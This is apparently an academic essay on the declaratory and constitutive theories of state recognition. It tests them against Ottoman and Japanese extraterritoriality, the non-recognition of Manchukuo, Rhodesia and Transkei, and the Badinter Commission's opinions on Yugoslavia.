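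Kilibarda finds no general rule that requires states to respect an entity merely because it meets the criteria, and he infers that they are free not to. This inference assumes that states may do whatever no rule forbids. Kunz thought that general international law does contain a norm that sets the requirements for a state to come into existence, and that effective control is enough to satisfy it. A declaratory theorist could also say that C has already accepted the relevant rule by promising in the Charter not to use force against any state. The argument was supposed to establish that C is free to send an army against E, and this does not follow from C's uncontroversial freedom to refuse E a treaty.

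The disagreement is therefore partly about custom, which is hard to establish. Kilibarda warns that few governments publish their views on what recognition does, and that many probably have no settled view. Their conduct in hard cases is often better evidence than their statements.

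## Japan and the Ottoman Empire: admission on terms set by European powers

In the nineteenth century a few European governments largely controlled which countries received full rights under international law. Their dealings with the Ottoman Empire and Japan are a useful test of the two theories because both countries had territory, people, a government and treaties throughout, yet lacked equal status for decades. The clearest sign of this inequality was extraterritorial jurisdiction. British courts in Istanbul and Yokohama, rather than local judges, tried British subjects accused of crimes there.

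### The standard of civilization

European lawyers justified this arrangement by arguing that international law applied in full only among "civilized" states. Gerrit Gong later tried to reconstruct what they meant in *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society*, and Prott's (1987) review of the book lists his five requirements. A civilized state protected life, property and freedom of trade and religion, especially for foreigners. It had a reasonably efficient bureaucracy and could organize its own defense. It followed international law, including the laws of war, and had courts and published codes that offered justice to foreigners and natives alike. It maintained permanent diplomatic channels. It also conformed to the accepted norms of "civilized" society, which ruled out polygamy and slavery.

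The second and fourth requirements resemble the Montevideo criteria of government and capacity to enter into relations. Under the fifth, a country had to become more like the European powers judging it. Gong noticed that the standard was circular, because it reflected the norms of liberal Europe and a country that did not follow those norms was therefore uncivilized by definition.

Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, doubts that there was a definite standard of civilization. The jurist Thomas Walker called civilization "purely relative". Thomas Lawrence thought that no general rule was possible and that the powers should judge each case on its merits. Oppenheim required a new member to be civilized and in constant contact with the existing members, but this leaves "civilized" undefined. The jurists also disagreed about procedure. William Hall thought a country could join without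 any express act, while Lawrence wanted acceptance by all existing members or by "the most important of them". Lai concludes that the language of civilization was mostly a cover for power politics. Even if that goes too far, a country could hardly prove that it met a standard the powers had not written down.

In 1883, in a passage that Lai quotes at length, the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into three concentric zones, each owed a different kind of recognition. In his scheme, the states of Europe and the independent states of the Americas were owed full political recognition. Turkey, Persia, China, Siam and Japan were owed partial recognition, which in practice meant that European governments exchanged envoys with them but kept European courts on their soil. Everyone else was owed "natural, or mere human recognition", and Lorimer did not think lawyers had to apply the law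 of nations to them.

This ranking rested on racial and religious prejudice, which Lorimer presented as science. His theory of recognition anticipated Lauterpacht's. He held that a state with the will and the power to reciprocate had a right to recognition, and that other states had a duty to grant it. But he admitted that, without a central authority, each existing state would decide what the requirements were and judge the facts, so it could bend both to suit its prejudices.

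Lorimer believed that Islam excluded the will to reciprocate, so he would not have granted the Ottoman Empire full recognition however much it reformed its government. He was more hopeful about Japan, writing that if it kept up its rate of progress for another twenty years, Europeans might have to consider whether it was entitled to full recognition.

### The Ottoman Empire from Paris to Lausanne

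The capitulations exempted foreigners in the Ottoman Empire from local courts. They were a set of grants and treaties under which sultans had for centuries let European merchants live under the authority of their own consuls. The early sultans granted these privileges from a position of strength, to encourage trade, but by the nineteenth century European lawyers interpreted them differently. *The Ottoman Empire, the Origins of Extraterritoriality, and International Legal Theory* argues that jurists came to class China, Japan and other countries as "semi-civilized" partly by thinking about Ottoman consular jurisdiction.

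The Ottoman Empire fought Russia in the Crimean War alongside Britain, France and Sardinia, and the Treaty of Paris ended the war on 30 March 1856. In Article 7, the rulers of Britain, Austria, France, Prussia, Russia and Sardinia declared the Ottoman government "admitted to participate in the advantages of the public law" and concert of Europe. They also promised to respect the empire's independence and territorial integrity.

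Textbooks have usually treated Article 7 of the Treaty of Paris as making Turkey a person in international law for the first time. *The Treaty of Paris and Turkey's Status in International Law* (1943) contrasts this view with that of the international lawyer H. A. Smith, who thought the article only admitted Turkey to the European group of powers and made no practical difference to its legal position. Earlier treaties support Smith. Those of 1774 and 1791 had already promised certain envoys in the empire the protection of the law of nations, and in 1854 Britain and France had signed a military aid treaty with the sultan. The empire was also a party to the Treaty of Paris itself, which is hard to explain if it gained the capacity to make treaties only through Article 7.

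Before 1856, the law that applied to the Ottoman Empire differed slightly from the law that applied within Europe. Lord Stowell, a British admiralty judge at the start of the nineteenth century, remarked that the empire's inhabitants did not have "exactly the same Law of Nations with ourselves", and he declined to hold them to the full rigor of that law. This suggests that the empire was a legal person of lower rank.

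The Ottoman Empire's rank hardly changed after the 1856 Treaty of Paris. *A Victorian Embarrassment* explains that the treaty created a problem for British politicians because it implied that the sultan had full sovereign rights, which were incompatible with the capitulations. Britain kept the capitulations anyway. Its commercial treaty with the Ottoman government confirmed British privileges "now and for ever", according to an 1880 parliamentary summary held by the National Library of New Zealand.

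*Legal Imperialism* (Kayaoglu, 2010) describes a case in which a European state contested an Ottoman court's jurisdiction half a century after Article 7. In July 1905 a bomb meant for the sultan killed 26 people. Charles Edouard Joris, a Belgian, confessed to preparing and placing it. An Ottoman court sentenced him to death, but Belgium, one of the smaller states in Europe, insisted that only a Belgian consular court could try him, and the Ottoman government eventually released him.

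The promise of territorial integrity was also poorly kept. France occupied Tunisia in 1881, Italy (Sardinia's successor) took Tripoli in 1912, and Britain declared a protectorate over Egypt in 1914, although all three territories were at least nominally Ottoman.

The Ottoman government announced in 1914 that it was abolishing the capitulations, and the other powers protested. The matter was settled only after Turkish nationalists defeated a Greek army in Anatolia in 1922. In Article 28 of the Treaty of Lausanne, signed in July 1923, the parties accepted the "complete abolition of the Capitulations in Turkey in every respect" (text held by the Qatar Digital Library).

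### Japan from 1858 to 1899

Japan came under a similar system much faster. In 1858 it signed commercial treaties with the United States, Britain and three other powers, a few years after American warships forced it to open its ports. These treaties and later agreements gave foreigners consular courts, barred Japan from setting its own tariffs, and required it to extend to its treaty partners any favor it granted to others, without receiving the same in return. By the mid-1880s, according to Kayaoglu, 44 Western courts were operating in Japan's treaty ports.

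Japanese resentment grew after the British freighter *Normanton* sank in a storm in October 1886. All the Japanese passengers drowned, while the British officers and crew escaped in the lifeboats. The British court at Hyogo cleared the crew of misconduct. A second British court later sent the captain to prison for three months, but Japanese judges had no part in either decision.

Japan's governments after 1868 tried to remove the justification for these courts. They introduced a penal code based on French law in 1882 and a constitution in 1889, and worked on civil and commercial codes through the 1890s. Britain agreed to give up its jurisdiction in a treaty signed in London on 16 July 1894. Article XX, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, provided that British jurisdiction would "absolutely and without notice cease and determine" once the treaty took effect, and that Japanese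 courts would take over.

In return, British subjects gained the right to live, travel and trade throughout Japan, where they had previously needed passports to visit the interior. The treaty could not take effect for at least five years, and a separate Japanese note dealt with the operation of the new codes, which suggests that Britain wanted to see them working before its courts in Japan closed. Japan also undertook to join the international conventions on copyright and industrial property before then.

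The treaty came into force on 17 July 1899, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan*. Japan was still not fully equal, because a protocol fixed Japanese duties on a list of British goods but fixed no British duties in exchange. On 17 July 1910, the earliest date the treaty allowed, Japan gave notice to end it.

### Legal persons with unequal rights

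A declaratory theorist can accept most of this history by distinguishing whether an entity has rights and duties under international law from whether it has the same ones as other states. Similarly, a fifteen-year-old can own a house and sue a trespasser, although she usually cannot sell the house by herself. On this view, the Ottoman Empire and Japan were states throughout, and European governments denied them only legal equality with other states.

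The consular courts support this reading. Britain's authority to try people in Japan came from treaties with Japan, and Japan could grant that authority only if it was already a legal person. The 1894 treaty lists the agreements of 1854, 1858 and 1866 and provides that they will "cease to be binding", so both governments assumed that they had been binding until then. Nor is a theory of recognition needed to explain Japan's loss of jurisdiction. Japan gave up jurisdiction by treaty, under pressure, at a time when a threat of force did not invalidate a treaty under international law.

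This explanation does not easily account for the pattern of the bargains. Kayaoglu points out that Europeans in Latin America also complained about local courts and asked for consular ones, but Western governments never imposed the system there. The closest equivalent was a mixed commission that Uruguay briefly set up in 1857. Belgium, Greece and Switzerland enjoyed extraterritorial rights in the Ottoman Empire or China, while the Ottoman Empire had none even in the small Balkan states, where many Muslims lived. If these were simply deals between strong and weak countries, some weak Western states should have lost jurisdiction too. Membership in the "civilized" group made a difference that neither strength nor the individual treaties can explain.

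Japan's experience gives the constitutive theory some support, because European governments decided when Japan could try their citizens for crimes committed on its territory. Trying such crimes is among a state's most basic powers, much closer to what Crawford calls basic rights than to optional relations such as embassies. But the European governments' control over it shows only that recognition conferred equal rank. A constitutive theory of statehood would have to show that Japan was not a state in 1880, when it was already making treaties and exchanging envoys with the governments that refused to treat it as an equal.

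The declaratory theory remains tenable but explains less, because a state could lack jurisdiction over foreign criminals for decades. Proving that it was a state therefore left much of its legal position unsettled. Article 4 of the Montevideo Convention later addressed this gap by declaring states juridically equal.

### Did Japan pass a test or become too strong to refuse?

Japan met a series of demands that its treaty partners made in negotiations, and those partners could have asked for more. The codes, the courts and the five-year wait, after which Britain kept its side of the bargain, support the view that Japan earned its equality. There is weaker support for the view that it met published criteria, because Gong's list dates from 1984 and the jurists of the time offered nothing so definite.

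The rival explanation is that Japan's military strength changed European minds. The usual evidence is Japan's victory over China in 1894–95, but that cannot have persuaded Britain, which signed the treaty nine days before the fighting began. Still, Britain may already have seen Japan as a rising power and a useful friend against Russia, and other governments signed similar treaties during and after the war.

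The Ottoman Empire adopted commercial and penal codes based on French law in the 1850s, decades before Japan's penal code, but the capitulations remained. They ended with the Treaty of Lausanne in 1923, after a Turkish military victory and three years before Turkey adopted its Swiss-based civil code. Turkey did agree to employ European legal advisers for a time, so the other powers were still concerned about its courts. Still, the empire's legal progress seems unlikely to explain when the capitulations ended.

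Strength also mattered because a country that could not defend itself was unlikely to remain independent long enough for anyone to judge its legal codes. Kayaoglu lists sixteen countries in which British extraterritorial jurisdiction began and ended. It ended by negotiation in only five (Japan, Turkey, Iran, Thailand and China). In the other eleven, it ended because a foreign power occupied the country or made it a protectorate.

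Compliance and strength are difficult to separate in Japan's case because Japan used the war to display both. Lai describes how Japanese officials and scholars presented their own army as law-abiding and accused China of violating almost every rule of war. Miyazaki's *Master Practitioner of International Law* (2022) likewise explains Japan's rise through its practice of international law. Japan's legal skill would have mattered less if it had lost the war. But China, whose leaders made less use of the language of international law, did not end consular jurisdiction until 1943.

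Equality also allowed Japan to take part in the system of extraterritorial jurisdiction to which it had been subject. Kayaoglu notes that Japan effectively imposed its own jurisdiction over Japanese citizens in China and Korea only after the foreign courts in Japan had closed. When Turkey negotiated the end of the capitulations at Lausanne, Japan was one of the seven powers on the other side of the treaty, according to the preamble in Milestone Documents' *Treaty of Lausanne* (1923).

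## Manchukuo, Rhodesia and Transkei: recognition refused to governments in control

Within a decade of Lausanne, most of the world was refusing to recognize Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in northeastern China. Lawyers call such a coordinated refusal collective non-recognition, and states usually resort to it when they think an entity was created unlawfully. It bears on the two theories because some of the governments denied recognition were firmly in control.

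### Manchukuo and the Stimson doctrine

On 18 September 1931 officers of the Japanese army that guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria set off an explosion on the line, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy the region. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of State, had neither troops nor sanctions to offer China. On 7 January 1932 he sent identical notes to Japan and China, declaring that the United States did "not intend to recognize any situation, treaty or agreement" brought about in violation of the 1928 treaty renouncing war. This became known as the Stimson doctrine. In March the Assembly of the League of Nations, which the United States had never joined, resolved that League members had to follow the same rule, and Article 11 of the Montevideo Convention repeated the idea the next year.

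Stimson wrote his note before Manchukuo's founders proclaimed the state on 1 March 1932, with Puyi, the last emperor of China, at its head. Japan recognized it in September.

The League had meanwhile sent a commission under Lord Lytton to investigate. Its report, published in October 1932, found that Manchukuo was mainly the creation of Japanese troops and officials, not of a "genuine and spontaneous independence movement". It also found that Japanese officials and advisers held the real power in the government. On 24 February 1933 the League Assembly adopted a report that drew on these findings and ruled out recognition of Manchukuo in law or in fact. Forty-two members voted for it, Siam abstained and Japan voted against. The Japanese delegates walked out, and a month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

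El Salvador recognized Manchukuo in 1934, Italy and Franco's Spain in 1937, and Germany in 1938. Several governments allied with or controlled by Germany or Japan also recognized it during the war. The Soviet Union withheld formal recognition but sold Manchukuo a railway in 1935. Soviet troops overran the country in August 1945, and it reverted to China.

Declaratory theorists can easily explain Manchukuo. On Lytton's findings it was never independent of Japan, so it did not meet the criteria for statehood, and other states were right to say so. Stimson, however, objected to the way Japan was acquiring control, and his objection would have applied equally if the new government had later become independent of Japan. To test whether an unlawful origin is enough to prevent statehood, we need a case in which no other state controlled the government.

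### Rhodesia, 1965 to 1980

Rhodesia comes close to this. White settlers had dominated it since the 1890s. Cervenka (1971) quotes a British scholar who says their rule began with an agreement that "diddled" the local ruler, Lobengula, out of the mineral rights in his lands. From 1923 Southern Rhodesia was a British colony that governed most of its own internal affairs. By the early 1960s Britain was granting its African colonies independence under majority rule, but it refused independence to Rhodesia while about one-twentieth of the population held nearly all political power. On 11 November 1965 the prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence without British consent.

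Six months earlier, in Resolution 202, the Security Council had asked states not to accept such a declaration. On 12 November, in Resolution 216, it called on them not to recognize "this illegal racist minority régime". Eight days later, in Resolution 217, it found that the declaration had "no legal validity", called on Britain to put down the rebellion, and asked states to break off economic relations and stop supplying oil. France abstained on both November resolutions because it considered the matter Britain's internal affair, and no member voted against either.

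In December 1966 the Council imposed its first mandatory economic sanctions, and in May 1968 it extended them to nearly all trade and told states to turn away anyone traveling on a Rhodesian passport, except on exceptional humanitarian grounds. In March 1970, after Smith's government had declared a republic, the Council adopted Resolution 277, which obliged states not to recognize it. Vidmar (2012), in *Explaining the Legal Effects of Recognition*, points out that this was the only one of the Council's main resolutions on recognizing Rhodesia or the South African homelands that it adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures. States complied with the other resolutions too.

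States complied with the sanctions on Rhodesia much less than with the call not to recognize it. South Africa and Portugal, which then ruled neighboring Mozambique, kept Rhodesia supplied, though neither formally recognized it. In 1971 the US Congress allowed American companies to import Rhodesian chrome.

Smith's government had an army, courts and a civil service, and it collected taxes across the country. In March 1968 it hanged three men whom the Queen had reprieved, and Britain could not prevent the executions. Rhodesia relied heavily on South African help, and more so as a guerrilla war spread in the 1970s, but South Africa neither created nor ran its government. Hillgruber (1998), in *The Admission of New States to the International Community*, says that other states did not base their refusal on doubts about the regime's control. The timing supports him, because in May 1965 the Council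 could not have assessed how effective a government would be after independence.

In 1979 Smith was replaced by a black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa, under a constitution that reserved 28 of 100 parliamentary seats for whites. Other states still refused recognition, and the Council declared the election that brought Muzorewa to power null and void. After talks in London that autumn, the parliament in Salisbury voted to give up its claim to independence, a British governor arrived, and the guerrilla parties took part in a new election. Zimbabwe became independent on 18 April 1980.

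### Transkei, 1976 to 1994

South Africa declared Transkei independent on 26 October 1976, the first of four "homelands" to be given that status. The apartheid government assigned black South Africans to homelands by language and descent so that it could treat them as foreigners in the rest of the country. The law that created Transkei took South African citizenship from Xhosa speakers, including many who had never lived there. On the same day, the UN General Assembly declared the independence invalid and called on governments to deny Transkei any form of recognition. The vote was 134 to none, with the United States abstaining.

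Transkei depended on South Africa, which gave other states a factual reason to refuse recognition that they did not have for Rhodesia. South African grants paid for most of Transkei's budget, and South African officials held many senior posts. When Lesotho complained in December 1976 that border posts with Transkei had been closed to force it to recognize the new government, the Security Council treated the closure as an act of South Africa. In 1978 Transkei broke off diplomatic relations with South Africa, the only UN member that recognized it, over a land dispute, but continued to accept South African funding.

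Transkei's dependence on South Africa is not a conclusive reason to deny that it was a state. Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, also depended on South Africa for jobs and revenue, and nobody doubted that Lesotho was a state. A supporter of Transkei could also say that, unlike Rhodesia, it had the consent of its parent state. When Belgium consented to the Congo's independence, other states overlooked the near collapse of the Congolese government.

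South Africa's consent did not have this effect because its purpose was to advance apartheid. *International attitudes on the recognition of Transkei* (Geldenhuys, 1979) sets out the argument that if apartheid is contrary to international law and Transkei is a product of apartheid, then its existence as a separate state "must also be illegal". That argument does not depend on how independent Transkei was. Since illegality and lack of independence were both available as grounds for refusal, we cannot tell from this case which was needed. Transkei rejoined South Africa in 1994, when apartheid ended.

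### Hillgruber's futility argument

Hillgruber thinks Rhodesia proves the constitutive theory. He argues that governments refused to recognize Rhodesia to keep it from acquiring the legal status of a state. If population, territory and effective government were enough to confer that status, Rhodesia would already have had it, and the refusal would have been "futile", an expression of censure with no significant legal consequence. States plainly did not regard their refusal that way.

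Customary international law depends partly on what governments accept as law. If nearly every government believed that Rhodesia was not a state, that belief is itself evidence about the law. This weakens the objection that governments could have been wrong about what they achieved by refusing recognition.

Hillgruber also answers the objection that the constitutive theory would leave unrecognized territory open to conquest. He argues that if Rhodesia was not a state, it was still British territory, which Zambia had no right to annex. He says the same of the homelands, which other states went on treating as parts of South Africa. He concedes that Palestine was different when the British mandate ended in 1948, because no sovereign was left with title to it. His argument deals with the example of C invading E where a parent state still has title, but it protects the parent's rights and does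 not protect the new government against the parent.

The futility argument holds only if the traditional factual criteria for statehood are the only criteria and a state automatically has all the rights of statehood. Declaratory theorists can reject either assumption.

The recognitions that did take place are also evidence against Hillgruber's conclusion. On the strict constitutive theory, Transkei was a state for South Africa, and Manchukuo was a state for Japan and El Salvador. But the General Assembly declared Transkei's independence invalid and made no exception for South Africa. Hillgruber himself writes that Rhodesia under white minority rule was "in no way able to be recognized". If he is right, an attempt by Portugal to recognize Rhodesia would have failed, and something besides the recognizers' will determines who can become a state.

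Hillgruber would say that recognizing states apply a standard of their own, which is whether a new state is able and willing to carry out its international obligations. Britain would recognize the new Latin American republics only if they helped to end the slave trade, and the League set a similar condition for admitting Ethiopia. Rhodesia failed the standard because its government rejected the right of colonial peoples to self-determination. Hillgruber insists that existing states have the final say on whether a candidate meets the standard, but in Rhodesia's case the Security Council eventually obliged them all to refuse recognition.

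### Is lawful creation a criterion of statehood?

Many lawyers who accept the declaratory theory deny that the criteria for statehood are purely factual. They hold that international law now also requires that the creation of a state not violate certain basic rules. On this view, Rhodesia was never a state because it failed this requirement, and the governments that refused to recognize it were reporting its status correctly. Their refusal was no more futile than a registrar's refusal to record a bigamous marriage.

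Crawford argues in the preface to *The Creation of States in International Law* that if effectiveness is the only basis for statehood, the law cannot protect self-determination, fundamental human rights, or the rule against annexing territory by force.

Lawyers disagree about how to word the additional criterion. Geldenhuys reports the suggestion that a new government must not rest on "a systematic denial in its territory of certain civil and political rights". This is too broad to describe practice, since states have recognized many new dictatorships, and South Africa remained a state and a UN member throughout apartheid. A narrower criterion fits the cases better, namely that a state cannot arise through unlawful force or the denial of a people's right to self-determination. This criterion applies to how a state is created, which explains why South Africa, founded in 1910, kept its statehood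 while Transkei never gained it.

The criterion has some support beyond Rhodesia. The League applied a similar rule to Manchukuo three decades earlier, and the General Assembly proclaimed the right of colonial peoples to self-determination in 1960, five years before Smith's declaration. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said that the Security Council had condemned declarations such as Rhodesia's because they were connected with unlawful force or other grave violations of fundamental norms. The court also said that being unilateral did not make them illegal.

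Hillgruber thinks the lesson of Rhodesia applies, if at all, only to colonies where a racist minority secedes to set up a new state. His caution is fair on self-determination, since a few cases in southern Africa cannot support a rule about minority governments everywhere. It is less convincing for the rule on unlawful force, which states applied to Manchukuo and again in 1983, when the Security Council declared the independence of the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus legally invalid.

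Adding this criterion also makes the declaratory theory less attractive, since it appealed partly because anyone could check population, territory and control. Whether a state's creation violated a people's right to self-determination is a legal judgment, and a government that dislikes a new neighbor can easily persuade itself that a violation occurred. This hardly mattered for Rhodesia, because the Security Council had answered the question and no government was prepared to defend the opposite answer.

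### Talmon's reply: a state without the rights of a state

Talmon (2005), in *The Constitutive Versus the Declaratory Theory of Recognition*, rejects Hillgruber's other assumption, that a state automatically has all the rights of one. Talmon argues that an entity that meets the traditional criteria is a state even if its creation was unlawful. In his view, collective non-recognition withholds the rights that would normally follow but does not prevent statehood, much as suspending a doctor stops her from practicing but does not remove her medical degree.

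Talmon separates non-recognition in response to a violation of international law from ordinary political refusals, such as the US refusal to recognize the Soviet government. Vidmar quotes him as saying that such non-recognition has "a clearly defined scope" and concerns an objective legal status, not the subjective will of each government. So Talmon does not think that states may take away another state's rights whenever they like.

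Talmon's account has the advantage of acknowledging that Rhodesia had a working government for fourteen years. It seems artificial to describe the country as a British colony when Britain could not stop an execution there. His account also explains why the Security Council could condemn Rhodesia in 1977 for "acts of aggression" against Mozambique, a term that the General Assembly had defined three years earlier as the use of force by a *state*. Hillgruber would answer that states recognize an entity to a limited extent when they hold it responsible in this way. This tacit recognition argument has the same weakness here as it did over Israel, because the Council was denying Rhodesia any recognition at the time. But the condemnation is not strong evidence for Talmon either, because the Council still described Rhodesia as a British colony in rebellion, and rebels can have duties under international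 law without being a state.

Two other facts are harder for Talmon to explain. The Council called on Britain to put down the rebellion, and African governments urged Britain to send troops. Yet if Rhodesia was a state, Article 2(4) of the Charter should have protected it from British force. Talmon can say that this protection was among the rights withheld, but that leaves Rhodesia with very little of statehood except its duties. It is then unclear how his view differs in practice from the view that Rhodesia was not a state.

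If Rhodesia had been a state since 1965, Zimbabwe in 1980 would have been the same state with a new government and a new name, as Iran was after its revolution. Other governments instead treated Zimbabwe as a newly independent former British colony. A defender of Talmon could say that Rhodesia gave up its statehood in December 1979, when its parliament accepted British rule again. That is possible, but no government outside Rhodesia seems to have thought Rhodesia had any statehood to give up.

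The most likely explanation on this evidence is that Rhodesia was never a state because its creation was unlawful. The strict constitutive theory fits less well because it cannot easily explain why governments that might have wanted to recognize Rhodesia were forbidden to do so. The collective version of that theory is harder to rule out. Almost every government denied that Rhodesia was a state, and the evidence would look the same whether that denial prevented statehood or only reflected its absence.

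### The duty not to recognize

States no longer have to wait for the Security Council to tell them to withhold recognition. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafts statements of existing law, completed its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as customary law.

Article 40 concerns serious breaches of peremptory norms, which are rules that states cannot agree to set aside. The usual examples include the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and apartheid, and the right to self-determination. A breach is serious if it is gross or systematic. Under Article 41, no state may "recognize as lawful" a situation created by such a breach or help to maintain it, and states must cooperate to end the breach.

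*The Law of International Responsibility* explains that the duty arises only where the breach leads the wrongdoer to claim some legal status or right. A government that conquers a province, for example, claims title to it, and other states can refuse to recognize that title. Large-scale torture of prisoners also violates a peremptory norm, but the government responsible does not usually claim a new right as a result, so other states have nothing to refuse.

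The duty binds every state, including those the breach did not harm. Ronen's *Transition from Illegal Regimes under International Law* contrasts this with the creation of East Germany, which the three Western occupying powers regarded as a violation of their 1945 Potsdam agreement with the Soviet Union. Even if they were right, the dispute involved only those four states, and East Germany was not illegal with respect to a state such as Brazil, whereas a regime created through the breach of a peremptory norm would be.

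The articles are awkward to apply to Rhodesia because Article 40 covers breaches by a state, and Smith's government was not the government of a state if its independence was void. The Commission's commentary nevertheless cites the UN resolutions on Rhodesia in support of the duty. Manchukuo and Transkei are simpler cases, because the parties in breach would have been Japan and South Africa, which were undoubtedly states.

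Vidmar sees support for the constitutive theory in these rules. He argues that where a territory's situation is unlawful, the law presupposes that collective recognition could have constitutive effects, since otherwise there would be less reason to forbid it. This inference is reasonable, but it does not necessarily follow. The law also forbids people to buy stolen paintings, even where buying one does not make the buyer its owner. That ban makes theft less profitable, just as a ban on recognition denies a conqueror loans, trade agreements and allies.

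### Births, marriages and the Namibia exception

If every official act of an unlawful government were void, its birth certificates would be void too, and the people it ruled would suffer for its wrongdoing. The ICJ dealt with this problem in a case about Namibia, then called South West Africa. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate and refused to leave after the UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. In 1970 the Security Council asked the Court what South Africa's continued presence meant for other states.

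In *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971), the International Court of Justice advised that UN members had to treat South Africa's presence in Namibia as illegal and avoid dealings that implied it was legal, such as making treaties with South Africa on Namibia's behalf. The Court made an exception for acts "such as, for instance, the registration of births, deaths and marriages", which other states could not treat as invalid because their effects "can be ignored only to the detriment of the inhabitants". It applied similar reasoning to humanitarian treaties, because suspending them might harm the people of Namibia.

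*Adams v. Adams*, decided in England the year before, showed what could happen without such an exception. The court refused to recognize a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it had taken office under Smith's regime and had not sworn allegiance to the Queen, so the couple were still married under English law. The British government later made an order that allowed recognition of such divorces.

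The limits of the Namibia exception are sometimes uncertain. It clearly covers a marriage certificate but not a mining license that enriches the unlawful government. Court judgments are harder to classify, because the people who win them need them, but accepting them also lends some authority to the unlawful government's courts. Daloia (2024), in *Les juges nationaux et la CourEDH comme juges internes pour la mise en œuvre de l'exception Namibie*, places the attitude of national judges and the European Court of Human Rights to the exception somewhere between indifference and reverence.

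The European Court of Human Rights has gone furthest in giving effect to the acts of an unrecognized regime in its rulings on northern Cyprus. In *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001) it held that people there may have to take their complaints to the local courts before they can come to Strasbourg, even though only Turkey recognizes the state that runs those courts. The majority reasoned that the inhabitants still have to live there and need courts to protect them. Several judges dissented on this point. Requiring people to use an unlawful regime's courts goes well beyond accepting the birth certificates it issues, and a person whom Turkish troops had driven out of the north might reasonably doubt that the requirement benefited her.

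## Croatia and Bosnia: recognition before effective control

In 1992 the European Community, the United States and many other governments recognized Bosnia and Herzegovina although its own government held only part of the country, whereas Rhodesia's government had controlled its territory and could not obtain recognition. Croatia's case was similar to Bosnia's but less extreme. Yugoslavia, the parent state, opposed both departures, so these two cases, unlike the Congo's, may show whether recognition can make up for missing control when the former ruler has not consented.

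### From the declarations of June 1991 to UN admission

Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics: Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia, Serbia, Montenegro and Macedonia. By the spring of 1991 its collective presidency had broken down, partly because Serbia and its allies had blocked the Croatian member from taking his turn as chairman. Slovenia and Croatia had each held a referendum in which more than 90 percent of those voting chose independence, and both declared it on 25 June 1991.

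The Yugoslav army fought only briefly in Slovenia, but the war lasted longer in Croatia, where Serbs made up about 12 percent of the population. Local Serbs, with the army's support, took over Krajina and other areas. In July the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, persuaded Slovenia and Croatia to suspend their declarations of independence for three months. The suspension ended on 8 October without a settlement.

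The EC also convened a peace conference under Lord Carrington, a former British foreign secretary, and attached an Arbitration Commission to it. Lawyers usually call this body the Badinter Commission, after its French chairman, Robert Badinter. Craven (1996) explains in *The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia* that the Yugoslav presidency was supposed to appoint two of the five members but could not agree on anyone, so the EC's three appointees chose the other two. All five were senior judges from EC countries, and their opinions were not binding.

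EC governments recognized Slovenia and Croatia on 15 January 1992 and Bosnia on 6 April. The UN admitted all three on 22 May.

### The guidelines of 16 December 1991

On 16 December 1991 the EC's foreign ministers adopted guidelines for recognizing new states in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, along with a separate declaration on Yugoslavia. Yugoslav republics that wanted recognition had a week to apply. The Badinter Commission would advise on each application, and the decision would take effect on 15 January 1992.

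The ministers made recognition subject to "the normal standards of international practice and the political realities in each case", without listing the Montevideo criteria. Vidmar (2009), in *Democracy and State Creation in International Law*, takes the "normal standards" to be the traditional criteria. The reference to "political realities" arguably allowed the ministers to overlook those criteria.

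The ministers also ruled out recognizing entities that resulted from aggression, which matches the criterion of lawful creation that many lawyers drew from Manchukuo and Rhodesia. Their other conditions went well beyond any accepted criterion of statehood. A new state had to have a democratic basis, respect human rights and the rule of law, and guarantee the rights of minorities. It also had to accept commitments on disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation, and to settle questions of succession and regional disputes by agreement or, where appropriate, arbitration. Vidmar notes that the guidelines refer to the Charter of Paris, a 1990 European declaration under which democracy requires regular elections open to competing parties. General international law did not require such elections, and many UN members did not hold them.

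The Yugoslav republics faced further conditions. They had to accept a draft convention under which areas where a minority formed the local majority would have their own legislature, police and courts. They also had to declare that they had no territorial claims on a neighboring EC state. This condition was aimed at Macedonia, because Greece, which has a region of the same name, regarded the republic's name as a claim to Greek land.

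### The Badinter Commission on recognition

In November 1991 Carrington asked the Commission to consider a legal dispute between the Yugoslav republics. Serbia said some republics were seceding from a Yugoslavia that continued to exist. Other republics said Yugoslavia was breaking up and all six would be its equal successors.

The Commission answered in Opinion 1, dated 29 November, and started from the declaratory theory. It held that the existence or disappearance of a state is "a question of fact" and that the effects of recognition are "purely declaratory". Pellet's *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee* reproduces the text. The Commission reasoned that a federation exists only while its central organs represent its members and hold effective power. Four of the six republics had said they wanted independence, the federal organs no longer represented them, and the authorities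 could not enforce their own ceasefires. It concluded that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution".

Craven thinks the Commission's finding that Yugoslavia was in the process of dissolving was premature. Only Slovenia and Croatia had taken steps to assert independence, and the federal presidency was still operating in reduced form. He also doubts that a state can legally be in the process of dissolving, since it either still exists or does not. On his reading, the Commission was making a prediction. This had practical effects, because recognizing part of an existing state against its will may be unlawful intervention, whereas recognizing a successor to a dissolved state is not. Hillgruber says that EC governments with legal doubts about Croatia could agree to recognize it only after the Commission had given them this reasoning.

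In Opinion 8, of July 1992, the Commission found that Yugoslavia's dissolution was complete, partly because new states now had authority over all of its former territory and population. In support, it cited recognition and UN membership, saying that recognition has only declaratory value but "bears witness" to other states' conviction that the new state "is a reality". That month, however, the Bosnian government had no authority over most of Bosnia. The governments that had recognized it knew this, so their recognition was poor evidence of control.

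In Opinion 10, the Commission held that the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which Serbia and Montenegro had formed in April 1992, was a new state that met the legal criteria, although EC governments had not recognized it. It added that recognition is declaratory but also discretionary. Recognition can be both because a government can choose whether to acknowledge a fact publicly. Governments may grant recognition when and how they choose, provided they comply with fundamental rules such as those on the use of force and the rights of minorities. The limit concerning minorities was new, and Craven calls it highly unusual to suggest that a breach of minority rights should prohibit recognition.

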